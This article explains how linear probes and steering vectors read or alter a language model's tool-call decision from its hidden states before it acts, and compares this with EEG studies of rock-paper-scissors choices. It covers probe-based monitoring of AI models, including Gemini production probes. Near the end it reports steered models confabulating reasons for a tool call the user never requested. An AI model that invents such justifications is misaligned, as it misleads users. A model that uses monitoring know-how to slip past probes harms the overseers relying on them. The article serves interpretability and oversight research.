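# Reading an AI system's choice from its internal state before it acts: what the rock-paper-scissors brain experiments do and do not support

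## How a language model arrives at an output, and what reading it early would mean

In January 2016, news stories such as *Mind-Reading Computer Knows What You're About to Say* (2016) reported that a computer could identify a player's choice in rock-paper-scissors from brain waves before the player moved a hand. Could a similar decoder identify an AI system's action before the system takes it? These systems are mostly language models, programs that continue a text, which developers now connect to software that can send emails, issue refunds or delete files.

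A language model performs a sequence of calculations between receiving a request and acting on it, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record every one of them.

### From a request to an action

Suppose an employee types "delete the old backups" to an AI agent, a language model that the company has connected to its file storage. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The full input starts with the developer's instructions and a list of the available tools, with a description of each, and ends with the employee's four words.

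The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts these numbers, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens, so in later layers the list for "backups" can reflect that the backups are old and that somebody wants them deleted. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-14B, the model studied in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, or about 205,000 numbers for every token. A single number seldom means much by itself.

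After the last layer, a final step turns the newest token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With only three possible tokens, scored 2, 1 and 0, the model would raise the constant e to each score and divide by the total, giving probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different outputs. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the baseline score varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, even at a setting that keeps the randomness low. Because the random draw happens after the hidden state is computed, it limits how accurately any decoder can predict the token from that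 state. If a state gives "delete" a probability of 0.67 and the software draws at random, even a decoder that reads the state perfectly will predict the wrong token about one time in three.

The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. A language model produces all its text this way. Many models first write a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the final answer or action. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that does this and a non-thinking mode that skips it. In the backups example, the model might use its chain of thought to list the files in the folder, compare two meanings of "old" and settle on a limit of ninety days.

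The model then writes a tool call, which is more text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, the call might name a tool called `delete_files` and give the folder `backups` and a minimum age of 90 days. No backup has been deleted yet. The company's own software receives the call, runs the deletion and sends the result back as new text, and the model then continues. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, with the code running on the application's side.

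Some tools, including web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. They have usually finished running by the time the developer sees the call.

### Where on this route a choice could be read

There are four places where somebody could try to read the choice, and "before it appears" means something different at each.

| Reading point | What exists by then | What "before it appears" means |
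|---|---|---|
| After the prompt | The request and the list of tools | Before any reasoning and before the call |
| During the chain of thought | Part of the reasoning | Before the rest of the reasoning and before the call |
| Just before the call | All of the reasoning | Before the first word of the call |
| After the call, before it runs | The complete call, in plain text | Before the effect, though not before the text |

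The earliest point is the one that *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) relies on. The method runs the model once over the prompt, takes the hidden states of the last token and predicts from them whether the task needs a tool. (Whether a task needs a tool is not quite the same question as whether the model will call one.)

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) covered more of the process. They took readings at nine positions, from just before the first token of reasoning to the first token after it, including points 5%, 10% and so on up to 75% of the way through. The first and last positions can be far apart, since the average chain of thought in their undisturbed runs ranged from 158 tokens in one group of examples to 1,062 in another.

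They collected these readings afterwards, from finished transcripts. This is sound because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so running the model over the completed text recovers the states it had while writing. But a live monitor can't identify the point 5% of the way through the reasoning, because the total length is unknown until the reasoning ends.

"Before generation" can also mean just before the model acts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, read which tool a request needs at the last token of the prompt. In their tests on made-up tool lists, the prompt already contains the opening characters of the call, so the model writes the tool's name next, with no chain of thought in between. The lead time is a single token. Two studies can therefore both report reading a tool choice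 "before generation" when one reads it several hundred tokens earlier than the other.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token of a finished tool call to predict whether the call is correct. By that point the text already shows which tool the model chose, but a decoder might still detect from the hidden state that the choice was a bad one.

### How a probe works

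Researchers usually make such readings with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Early probes predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words, but researchers can train a probe on any property they have labels for, such as whether a run ended in a tool call.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Imagine a hidden state with three numbers instead of 5,120, and a probe that has one weight for each:

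- hidden state: (2.0, −1.0, 0.5)
- weights: (0.8, 0.3, −0.4)

The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results: 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. It then applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. For z = 1.1 the result is 0.75, an estimated 75% chance of a tool call. A different state, (−1.0, 0.5, 1.0), gives a sum of −1.05 and an estimate of 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5 for predicting a call, the probe predicts a call for the first state and no call for the second.

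Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes with this form and threshold. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume, their probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the model made no call. When a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton and a suitable search tool was available, the probability was 0.9992, and the model called the tool.

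To train the probe, a researcher runs the language model on many requests, saves the hidden states at the chosen layer and token, and labels each run by what the model did next. A standard procedure then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, to reduce a penalty. For each run, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true outcome. If the probe estimates a 0.75 probability of a call, the penalty is 0.29 if the call happens and 1.39 if it does not. Confident mistakes therefore receive the largest penalties.

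Running a trained probe takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this as the main advantage over using a second language model as the monitor, and report that their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Those probes look for users' requests for help with cyberattacks, so they classify the model's input rather than predict what the model is about to do.

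### How to tell whether a probe has found anything

A probe's score on its own training data is almost worthless, because a linear probe with 5,120 weights can fit nearly any labelling of a few hundred runs, even one made by coin flips. Researchers therefore hold some of the data out of training and score the probe only on that part. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) holds out 30% of its data. Esakkiraja and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four.

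The choice of layer can spoil a held-out test too. If a researcher trains one probe per layer, scores them all on the test data and reports the best, the result will be inflated, because some layer will do well by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data and leaving the test data untouched until the end. Kramár and colleagues separated the steps further by setting their threshold on validation data and testing on kinds of prompt that differed from those in both the training and validation sets, which is closer to how a probe would be used in practice.

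The most common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two runs that ended in a deletion, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that did not. Pairing each deletion run with each of the other runs makes six pairs. The deletion run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

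AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but an operator would also want to know how many deletions a probe catches and how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. The probe in this example has an AUROC of 0.83 at any threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one of the two deletions and flags one of the three harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both deletions at the same false-alarm rate.

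A probe may score well on held-out data simply because the outcome is easy to predict. The request in the running example contains the word "delete", so a program that only looked for that word would predict the deletion quite well without any access to the model. Careful studies therefore include a text baseline, a predictor that sees only the visible text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that works from the words of the prompt and a "majority" guess that always names the more common outcome. In When2Call, one of the test sets that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, a tool call is the right response in about 57% of the examples, so a program that always answered "tool" would match the answer key that often.

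How much can be predicted from the text alone varies greatly by task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier built on single words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A method that used hidden states outperformed the word classifier by 13 percentage points at judging whether a text's tone was positive or negative. Wu and colleagues found that identifying the needed tool from the request alone, with a separate program, worked about as well as identifying it from the hidden state.

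In *Why2Speak*, where the choice was whether the model should intervene, probes did only modestly better than the text baseline before the chain of thought and substantially better after it. That baseline used the input text, but a monitor could also read the chain of thought, so a fair text baseline at later reading points would need to include the reasoning the model had written so far.

### Changing the hidden state to see what happens

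Belinkov stresses that probing finds correlations, so it can establish that a hidden state contains some information but not that the model uses it. This limit applies even to a probe that beats every baseline, because the probe and the model are trained separately and the model need not rely on the pattern the probe has picked up.

Steering is a way to test this. The researcher averages the hidden states from runs that ended in a tool call, averages those from runs that did not, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction in the space of hidden states. Suppose that in the three-number example the direction is (2.0, −1.0, 0). Adding it to the "no call" state above gives (1.0, −0.5, 1.0), and the probe's estimate rises from 0.26 to 0.56. The researcher then lets the model continue from the altered state and checks whether it writes a tool call that it would not otherwise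 have written. The rise in the probe's estimate proves nothing by itself, because the arithmetic guarantees it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran this test on sets of 100 held-out examples and counted how often the action flipped. It flipped in the "Baby Shark" case, where the steered model called the volume tool and set the volume to 100. They steered the model while it processed the prompt and throughout its writing, whereas Wu and colleagues steered once, at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to switch the model from one tool to another. Across eight models, the steered models named the target tool in 56% to 78% of held-out pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

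Steering experiments need controls, because a large enough disturbance in any direction might change a model's behaviour. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, no actions flipped. Random directions of matching length switched at most three of Wu and colleagues' 210 pairs. Wu and colleagues also considered whether steering only raises the score of the target tool's name at the last moment, which would reveal little about how the choice is made. At the last layer, a direction designed to do only that worked at least as well as theirs. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, their direction switched more calls, which suggests that part of the choice takes shape before the model converts its hidden state into words.

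## What the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed

In the experiment behind the January 2016 headlines, participants said the Japanese words for "rock", "paper" and "scissors", first aloud and then silently. The researchers used a computer to try to identify the silent word from brain activity. The participants were not playing the game. Other researchers have recorded people playing against an opponent, and their results come closer to the claim in the news. One team predicted players' moves during the game, though it was wrong about one time in three.

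### Where the claim came from

The news stories credited a group led by Toshimasa Yamazaki, a professor at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan. The group works on a "silent speech" brain-computer interface (BCI) for people who cannot speak. The device would recognise words a person says only in their head, using electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages from the brain.

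Hirose, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) presented the group's latest results in *Silent Speech BCI* at a Japanese engineering conference on 17 December 2015. The newspaper *Nishinippon Shimbun* put the research on its front page on 4 January 2016, and many enquiries followed from media in Japan and abroad, according to Yamazaki (2018) in *Single-trial-EEG-based SSBCIJ system*, the final report on the group's grant. SoraNews24, an English-language site about Japan then called RocketNews24, summarised the newspaper's story. On 7 January, Discovery News published *Mind-Reading Computer Knows What You're About to Say*, which cites that summary and a *Daily Mail* article.

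Some details changed in the news coverage. The group's grant records describe ten participants, but SoraNews24 wrote of "a few dozen men and women" and Discovery News of a dozen "men, women and children". SoraNews24 described people saying and then thinking the game's three words, not playing the game. Discovery News opened with a computer that decodes its opponent's choice "before they move a hand", but the group's own accounts of the rock-paper-scissors work include no opponent and no hand movement.

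The group's use of the word "prediction" may have contributed to the confusion. Hisano, Yamamoto and colleagues subtitled their 2013 talk, *Silent speech BCI*, "Silent janken prediction from single-trial EEGs" (janken is the Japanese name for rock-paper-scissors). In this research, "prediction" means inferring a word from the EEG recorded while a person silently says it, not foreseeing a later action.

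### How the silent-speech decoder worked

*Decoding silent speech in Japanese from single trial EEGs* (Yamaguchi, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2015) is the closest full account of the method. They recorded EEGs from ten students using 19 scalp electrodes. In each trial, a drawing showed the student which word to say, aloud or silently. The students therefore did not choose the word, and anyone who could see the drawing would have known it before they said it.

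KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, has a summary of the project that describes a decoder with two phases, one for spoken words and one for silent words. In more detail, the steps were:

1. The participant says the words aloud while a computer records both the voice and the EEG. Every electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, so the researchers separate the mixture into components, estimate where each one originates and keep those from Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech.
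2. The researchers fit a Kalman filter, a procedure for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to the relationship between these components and the frequencies in the voice, in particular those that distinguish one vowel from another.
3. The participant says a word silently. With no voice to record, the Kalman filter receives only the EEG and estimates the frequencies that the voice would have had.
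4. The computer selects the word that best fits the estimated frequencies.

A decoder that recovers the vowels can identify the word in this task, because the three Japanese words, *gu* (rock), *choki* (scissors) and *pa* (paper), have no vowel in common. The names of the four seasons are harder to tell apart, because *haru* (spring), *natsu* (summer) and *fuyu* (winter) all end in the same vowel, and *aki* (autumn) has the same first vowel as *haru* and *natsu*.

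For the seasons, the group therefore built a hidden Markov model of each word, which describes statistically how one sound follows another. The decoder outputs the word whose model assigns the highest likelihood to the estimated sounds. The output is correct if it matches the word the participant was told to say.

The group expected an unspoken word to leave a trace in the EEG because of the readiness potential (or Bereitschaftspotential), a slow change in brain voltage that builds up before a voluntary movement or utterance. *Silent speech BCI* (Yamada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2012) assumed that this potential occurs before silent words as well as spoken ones, and averaged many trials of each kind to check. Yamazaki's progress report for 2015, *単一試行脳波を利用したサイレントスピーチ認識システム*, announced that the group had found it in silent speech and called this a world first. SoraNews24's explanation was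 that different sounds need different muscles, so preparing to make them should affect the brain's voltages differently.

The readiness potential is best known from Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people flexed a wrist whenever they liked and noted the position of a rotating dot when they felt the urge. The potential began a few hundred milliseconds before the average reported urge, and researchers still dispute whether this means that the brain has already decided. The potential is also hard to use for predicting a particular movement. Maoz, Ye and colleagues point out in *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* that researchers computed it by averaging 40 or more trials, aligned afterwards to the moment of movement. A live decoder has to work from a single trial, before the time of the movement is known.

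### What the accuracy figures measured

According to the KAKEN summary, the decoder correctly identified all the silent rock-paper-scissors words for ten healthy people. But Yamaguchi and colleagues published results only for the training data, and these are a poor guide to how well the decoder would work on new data. The same is true of a probe on a language model.

For the four season words, Yamaguchi and colleagues give one participant's accuracies as 86%, 29%, 43% and 100%. Random guessing among four words would be right 25% of the time, so the 29% is barely better than chance. The 100% is also hard to interpret alone, because a decoder can score highly on a single word simply by favouring that answer. A decoder that answered "winter" every time would score 100% on winter and 0% on the other three words.

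Other reports from the same year give different figures for the same kind of task. In *Silent Season BCI* (Ito, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015), the decoder chose between only two words and was right in 83% of "spring" trials and 67% of "summer" trials, where guessing would give 50%. Yamazaki's progress report gives 91%, 89%, 75% and 100% for spring, summer, autumn and winter.

The December 2015 talk, which is probably what the newspaper was reporting, had weaker results. Hirose and colleagues give accuracies of 39% for "spring" and 83% for "summer". These fell to 25% and 47% when the analysis did not use knowledge of which season the person had been silently saying. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two possible words and 25% of the time with four, so the 25% accuracy for "spring" is no better than guessing in either case.

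That second pair of figures is the relevant one for claims about reading minds, because a decoder in real use never knows the word beforehand. Yamazaki's progress report for 2015 lists recognising silent speech without this knowledge among the things the group still planned to try.

Hirose and colleagues also tested single characters, and these results are almost certainly the source of the best accuracy figure in the press. The decoder recognised *na* 88% of the time, *ru* 60%, *tsu* 13% and *ha* never, for an average of about 40%. Discovery News reported that the system identified single characters "up to 88 percent of the time", which was true only of *na*. SoraNews24 gave a range of 80 to 90 percent for all four. The talk may have included better results, since the abstract mentions a drastic improvement from using only the gamma band, the fastest brain rhythms, but gives no figure.

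The group's later results were more modest than the headlines. Yamazaki's final grant report gives accuracies of about 28% to 69% for four characters in silent speech (*a*, *ka*, *sa* and *na*). In *Real-Time Silent Speech BCI with Japanese Hiragana*, Gaborit and Yamazaki (2019) used a single electrode to recognise silent vowels and got just over 50% right within three seconds. More recently, *Decoding single-trial EEGs during silent Japanese words by the Transformer-like model*, by Yamazaki, Akasako and colleagues, presented evidence that it may be possible to decode two silent words, *ie* (house) and *iie* (no).

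### Predicting a move while the game is on

Four years before the headlines, Maoz and colleagues had built a system much closer to what the headlines described. They studied eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their skulls because doctors were evaluating them for surgery. Electrodes there can have a signal-to-noise ratio up to 100 times that of electrodes on the scalp. One patient's recordings were still too noisy to use, which left seven.

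The patients played matching pennies, a two-choice game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Each patient held down one button with each hand, watched a five-second countdown and then had to lift one hand within half a second of a "go" signal. The patient won ten cents for lifting a different hand from the opponent and lost ten cents for lifting the same one. Both players started with $5, and a patient who finished ahead of the opponent received the money in cash. Unlike Yamaguchi's students, the patients chose their own moves and had a reason to be unpredictable.

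Two of the patients played against the experimenter with the prediction system running live. Half a second before the go signal, the computer used part of the patient's brain activity to predict which hand the patient would lift. It then showed the experimenter which hand to raise, using an arrow on a screen behind the patient and a tone in one of the experimenter's ears, and the experimenter raised that hand.

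The predictions were right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for the other, or 68% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. A player with 68% accuracy would expect to win 34 rounds of a 50-round game and lose 16, for a profit of $1.80. Maoz and colleagues had not trained the system on the brain of the patient with the lower score, and instead used settings that had worked well on average for earlier patients. Patients had up to half a second to respond after the go signal, so the predictions came between half a second and one second before the hand moved.

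To make a prediction, the system used only slow voltage fluctuations, between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, a range similar to that of the readiness potential. In the training rounds, it searched each electrode's recordings for stretches of the countdown where the average signal before a left-hand lift differed clearly from the average before a right-hand lift. It then trained seven simple types of classifier on those stretches. One type tested whether a new signal was closer to the average "left" signal or the average "right" signal. For each new round, the system took a vote among the combinations of electrode, time window and classifier that had done best in training.

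The live system could handle only ten such combinations, so Maoz and colleagues also ran a larger version, with 20 to 30, on the recordings from all seven patients. In this version, each combination's vote started with a weight of 1, which rose by 0.1 after every correct prediction and fell by 0.1 after every wrong one. Suppose one combination with a weight of 1.2 votes "left" and two others, with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, vote "right". "Left" leads by 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the operator requires a margin of at least 0.2, the system makes no prediction for that round.

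Average accuracy on the recordings rose from about 65%, more than four seconds before the go signal, to 83% close to it. When the system could skip the 30% of rounds on which it was least certain, it was right on 92% of the rest, or about 64% of all rounds. Skipping therefore helps only where a missing prediction does less harm than a wrong one.

The 83% warrants more caution than the live result. Maoz and colleagues chose their frequency range and two of their rules for selecting time windows because these gave the best predictions. If they compared the options on the same recordings they later scored, the 83% is somewhat too high, as a probe's accuracy would be if a researcher chose its layer using the test data. The live sessions avoid much of this problem because the computer had to make its prediction before the patient moved, but they covered only two people.

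The 50% baseline also assumes that patients used both hands equally often. Maoz and colleagues discarded two games from one patient who kept raising the right hand whatever happened. A decoder could have exploited that habit without learning much about individual decisions. They also did not give the system the patient's earlier choices, which can help predict the next one.

In matching pennies, a patient who chooses "left" always prepares to lift the left hand too. The system may have detected the patient preparing to move, which would be enough to win the game but would not show how or when the patient chose that hand. Maoz and colleagues describe what they decoded as "preparatory motor signals".

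### Free choices read from the scalp

An experiment can separate the choice from the movement by changing which button stands for which choice. *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) did this with 31 pairs of players. They sat in separate rooms and played 480 games each while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their EEG. In each game, the players had two seconds to decide, then two seconds to press one of three buttons, and then saw the result for one second.

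The order of the buttons changed at random between blocks of 40 games, so the finger used for "rock" in one block might be used for "scissors" in the next. Because the researchers trained their classifiers on data from the whole experiment, a classifier that had learned only to recognise finger movements could do little to identify the choice. Moerel and colleagues conclude that this eliminated any contribution from movement.

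The design makes that explanation much weaker but does not quite rule it out. With only 12 blocks and a random order in each, a given player might have pressed the left button for "rock" more often than for "paper". Each player had a separate classifier, which could have picked up that player's imbalance, so the imbalances would not cancel out across the group.

Moerel and colleagues' classifiers could detect the player's own upcoming choice during the two-second decision phase, before the screen asked for a response. The largest Bayes factor in this phase was 57, meaning that the data were 57 times as probable if the classifiers did better than guessing (33.3%) as they were if the classifiers did not. In the response phase, the largest was 729,735. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is that an effect exists, so it can be large even if the classifiers are right only slightly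 more often than guessing.

The early signal also looks fragile. When Moerel and colleagues divided the players into match winners and losers, they reported finding the player's own choice in both groups during the response and feedback phases, but not during the decision phase. Halving the number of people makes a weak effect harder to detect, so this does not contradict the overall result, but it suggests the decision-phase signal was barely detectable even with all the players included.

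Moerel and colleagues averaged the EEG from four games in which the player had made the same choice and gave the classifier that average, so they did not predict individual games. If the noise in each recording is independent, averaging four recordings halves the noise, which makes a faint pattern easier to find. An opponent in a live game could not do this, because they would need four recordings of the same upcoming choice and would have to know that all four were of the same choice.

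The EEG in the decision phase also contained information about the previous round. The largest Bayes factor was 16,659 for the opponent's previous move, 57 for the player's own coming move, and 8 for the player's own previous move. Players do not choose at random, so their next choice is connected to the previous round. The classifier could therefore have predicted the coming choice partly from the player's memory of that round.

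Moerel and colleagues measured how predictable their players were using a Markov chain, a model that estimates the probability of each next move from previous moves. They gave it between 5 and 100 of a player's previous games, without any EEG data, and for most players its predictions were more accurate than the 33.3% expected from random play. Rock was the most frequent choice for 52% of players, paper for 34% and scissors for 15%. Many players also switched from one choice to another more often than the two times in three expected by chance.

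He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting rock–paper–scissors choices based on single‐trial EEG signals*, tried the harder task of predicting single games. Forty people each played 330 games against a computer. The researchers told them the computer followed a rule, though it chose at random, and offered a ¥10 bonus for winning more games than the computer. In each game the player had five seconds to think, then saw a countdown from three and a prompt to press one of three keys.

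He and colleagues divided the EEG into five frequency bands and looked for patterns across the scalp that differed between each pair of choices. A separate classifier compared each pair, and the choice with the most votes became the prediction. They trained the classifiers on the first two thirds of each player's games and tested them on the final third, which is closer to real use than mixing early and late games. They ran the analysis after the experiment.

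The experiments' headline figure, 88.57%, is the proportion of players (31 of the 35 with enough usable data) whose choices were predicted better than guessing by a statistically significant margin. It is not the accuracy of the predictions, which can be significant even when the margin is small. With 110 test games, a third of the full 330, an accuracy of about 42% would be significant at the usual 5% level, while guessing would give 33%.

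He and colleagues used the EEG from the last 1.5 seconds before the key press. Because this window runs right up to the press, a decoder that needs all of it has no lead time. The window can also include the moment when the prompt appears and the player begins to respond.

He and colleagues varied which key stood for which choice between players, but kept the assignment constant for each player. They also trained a separate classifier for each player, so a classifier that recognised only which finger was about to move would have predicted the choice equally well. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that single-trial EEG can reveal a coming key press than that it can reveal a decision between rock, paper and scissors. Moerel and colleagues provide better evidence about the decision, but it comes only from averages.

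### How close each experiment came

Two other systems that decode rock, paper and scissors gestures are easy to confuse with these. Honda and the Japanese institute ATR used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to make a robot hand copy a person's gesture with 85% accuracy about seven seconds after the person had made it (Honda, 2006). Another decoder used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to recognise gestures that participants made on instruction.

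The table compares the main results. None of them combines a free choice among three options with a live prediction before the movement.

| Experiment | Who chose | Timing of the signal | Data per prediction | Live or offline | Result, with guessing in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, season words | The experimenter | During silent speech, with no movement | Single trial | Offline | 29% to 100% per word for one person, in training (25%) |
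| Maoz and colleagues, live games | The player | Up to 0.5 s before the go signal | Single trial | Live | 68% in two patients (50%) |
| Maoz and colleagues, recordings | The player | Up to shortly before the go signal | Single trial | Offline | 83%, or 92% when skipping 30% of rounds (50%) |
| Moerel and colleagues | The player | In the 2 s before the response phase | Average of four trials | Offline | Better than guessing, with a Bayes factor of 57 (33%) |
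| He and colleagues | The player | In the last 1.5 s before the key press | Single trial | Offline | Significantly better than guessing for 31 of 35 players (33%) |
| Honda and ATR | Not stated | During the gesture | Single trial | Live, about 7 s late | 85% (33%) |

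## The view that choices are settled early and can be read

Noise limited what the brain experiments could show. Maoz and colleagues dropped one patient whose recordings were too noisy, and Moerel and colleagues averaged four games at a time to make a player's choice easier to detect. A language model's internal state can be recorded without this noise, because a computer calculates every number in it and can store them all. This is one reason to expect that an AI system's choices can be read early. The other is that probes have predicted whether a model would call a tool, or which answer it would give, before the model wrote any reasoning.

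### Why a model should be easier to read than a brain

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by a researcher who works on artificial neural networks, lists the advantages of studying such networks instead of brains. A researcher can record every neuron in a network without noise, for millions of inputs, whereas Moerel and colleagues had only 64 scalp electrodes.

A researcher can also repeat a language model's run, because the model starts every run with the same internal settings. The researcher can run one prompt a thousand times, or change a single word and compare the results. If the software draws tokens at random and the model calls a tool in 900 of 1,000 runs, the researcher has measured how likely that prompt is to produce the call. Human players get tired and remember the previous round, so an experimenter can't repeat a round of matching pennies under identical conditions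 and gets only one outcome from it.

The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, even if the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds, so outputs can differ between busy and quiet times. A researcher who controls the machine can avoid this by running the same set of requests each time.

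Perhaps the most useful advantage of a language model is that a researcher can alter a suspected signal with a small change to the program and see what follows. Maoz and colleagues predicted which hand a patient would lift, but they did not change the signal to see whether the other hand went up. Other laboratories can also download the same language model and repeat the test on the same neurons, which no one can do with a patient's brain.

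These advantages belong to whoever runs the model. A company that sends prompts to another firm's model normally receives only the output. Even someone with full access has to find out which of the many thousands of numbers for each token relate to the coming action.

### A tool choice read before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues investigated whether a reasoning model decides before or after it thinks. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two downloadable models with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each request, the model had to choose between calling a tool and replying without one.

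The requests came from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no available tool can help. The researchers counted the last three as "no tool". From BFCL, they took simple requests that a listed tool could handle and combined them with requests that no listed tool fitted.

They trained a separate logistic probe for each of the nine reading positions and each layer they sampled. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores can inflate the result, but with thousands of examples and only about ten layers, it could not raise the AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 0.90.

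The scores then fell, reaching their lowest point about 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning, and climbed to nearly 1.0 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks its first inclination. The drop may also depend on where the probe is applied. Before the reasoning starts, the model has just processed the whole request, and every prompt ends with the same formatting. At the 5% point, the probe is applied to whatever word the model is writing, and the hidden state there may mostly concern the next few words. The choice could be harder to detect at that token even if the model is just as inclined towards it.

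In more than 80% of cases, the probe before the reasoning and the probe at its end gave the same prediction, and the later probe's predictions matched what the model did almost perfectly. Two unrelated predictors that each predicted "tool" 57% of the time would agree in only about 51% of cases (0.57² + 0.43²). The early reading is informative, but it could differ from the later one in nearly a fifth of cases. In those cases, either the probe was wrong or the model changed course, and finding out when a choice stops changing takes other experiments.

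Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They could again read its tool choices before it began reasoning, but the early and late readings agreed less often than in the other two models.

### Pushing the choice the other way

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from the hidden states just before the reasoning:

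v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average hidden state in runs that ended in a tool call, and μ₋ is the average in runs that did not. They then replaced each hidden state h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away.

With α = 1, the formula would move the average "no tool" state exactly onto the average "tool" state, since μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊. Esakkiraja and colleagues used much higher values of α: 4, 8 and 12, or 10, 20 and 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the hidden states were much larger. They also applied the shift throughout each run.

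The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on. Each figure comes from 100 held-out examples.

| Model | Test set | Strength (α) | Tool calls that became "no tool" | "No tool" cases that became calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
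| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

Weaker pushes usually had less effect. At α = 4, Qwen3-4B dropped 10% of its calls on When2Call and added calls in 16% of the other cases. Attempts to suppress GLM-Z1-9B's calls on When2Call had little effect, with flip rates between 9% and 11% at all three strengths.

Disruption alone does not explain these flips, because the control direction from the true-or-false task was similar in size but flipped no choices in any model or test set.

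Steering also flipped choices more easily when the model's unsteered reasoning was longer. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward making a call on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens in cases that flipped and 158 in cases that resisted. The flipped cases had the longer average in all eight combinations of model, test set and direction, though one difference was tiny. If models reason longer about harder requests, the claim that choices are settled early is best supported for easy ones.

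In the "Baby Shark" example, Qwen3-4B produced a justification for a function call that the researchers had induced by steering. Without steering, it reasoned that the volume function could not play music. With α = 12, it identified the same mismatch, but then considered whether the user wanted the volume function and concluded: "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." The request had not mentioned the volume.

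Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted them into six categories. For Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call, the two judges agreed on the category in 58 flipped cases, and they classed 53 of these as "confabulated support", in which the model invents facts, default values or user wishes. The judges' instructions identified the steered response and the direction of steering, so the comparison was not blind.

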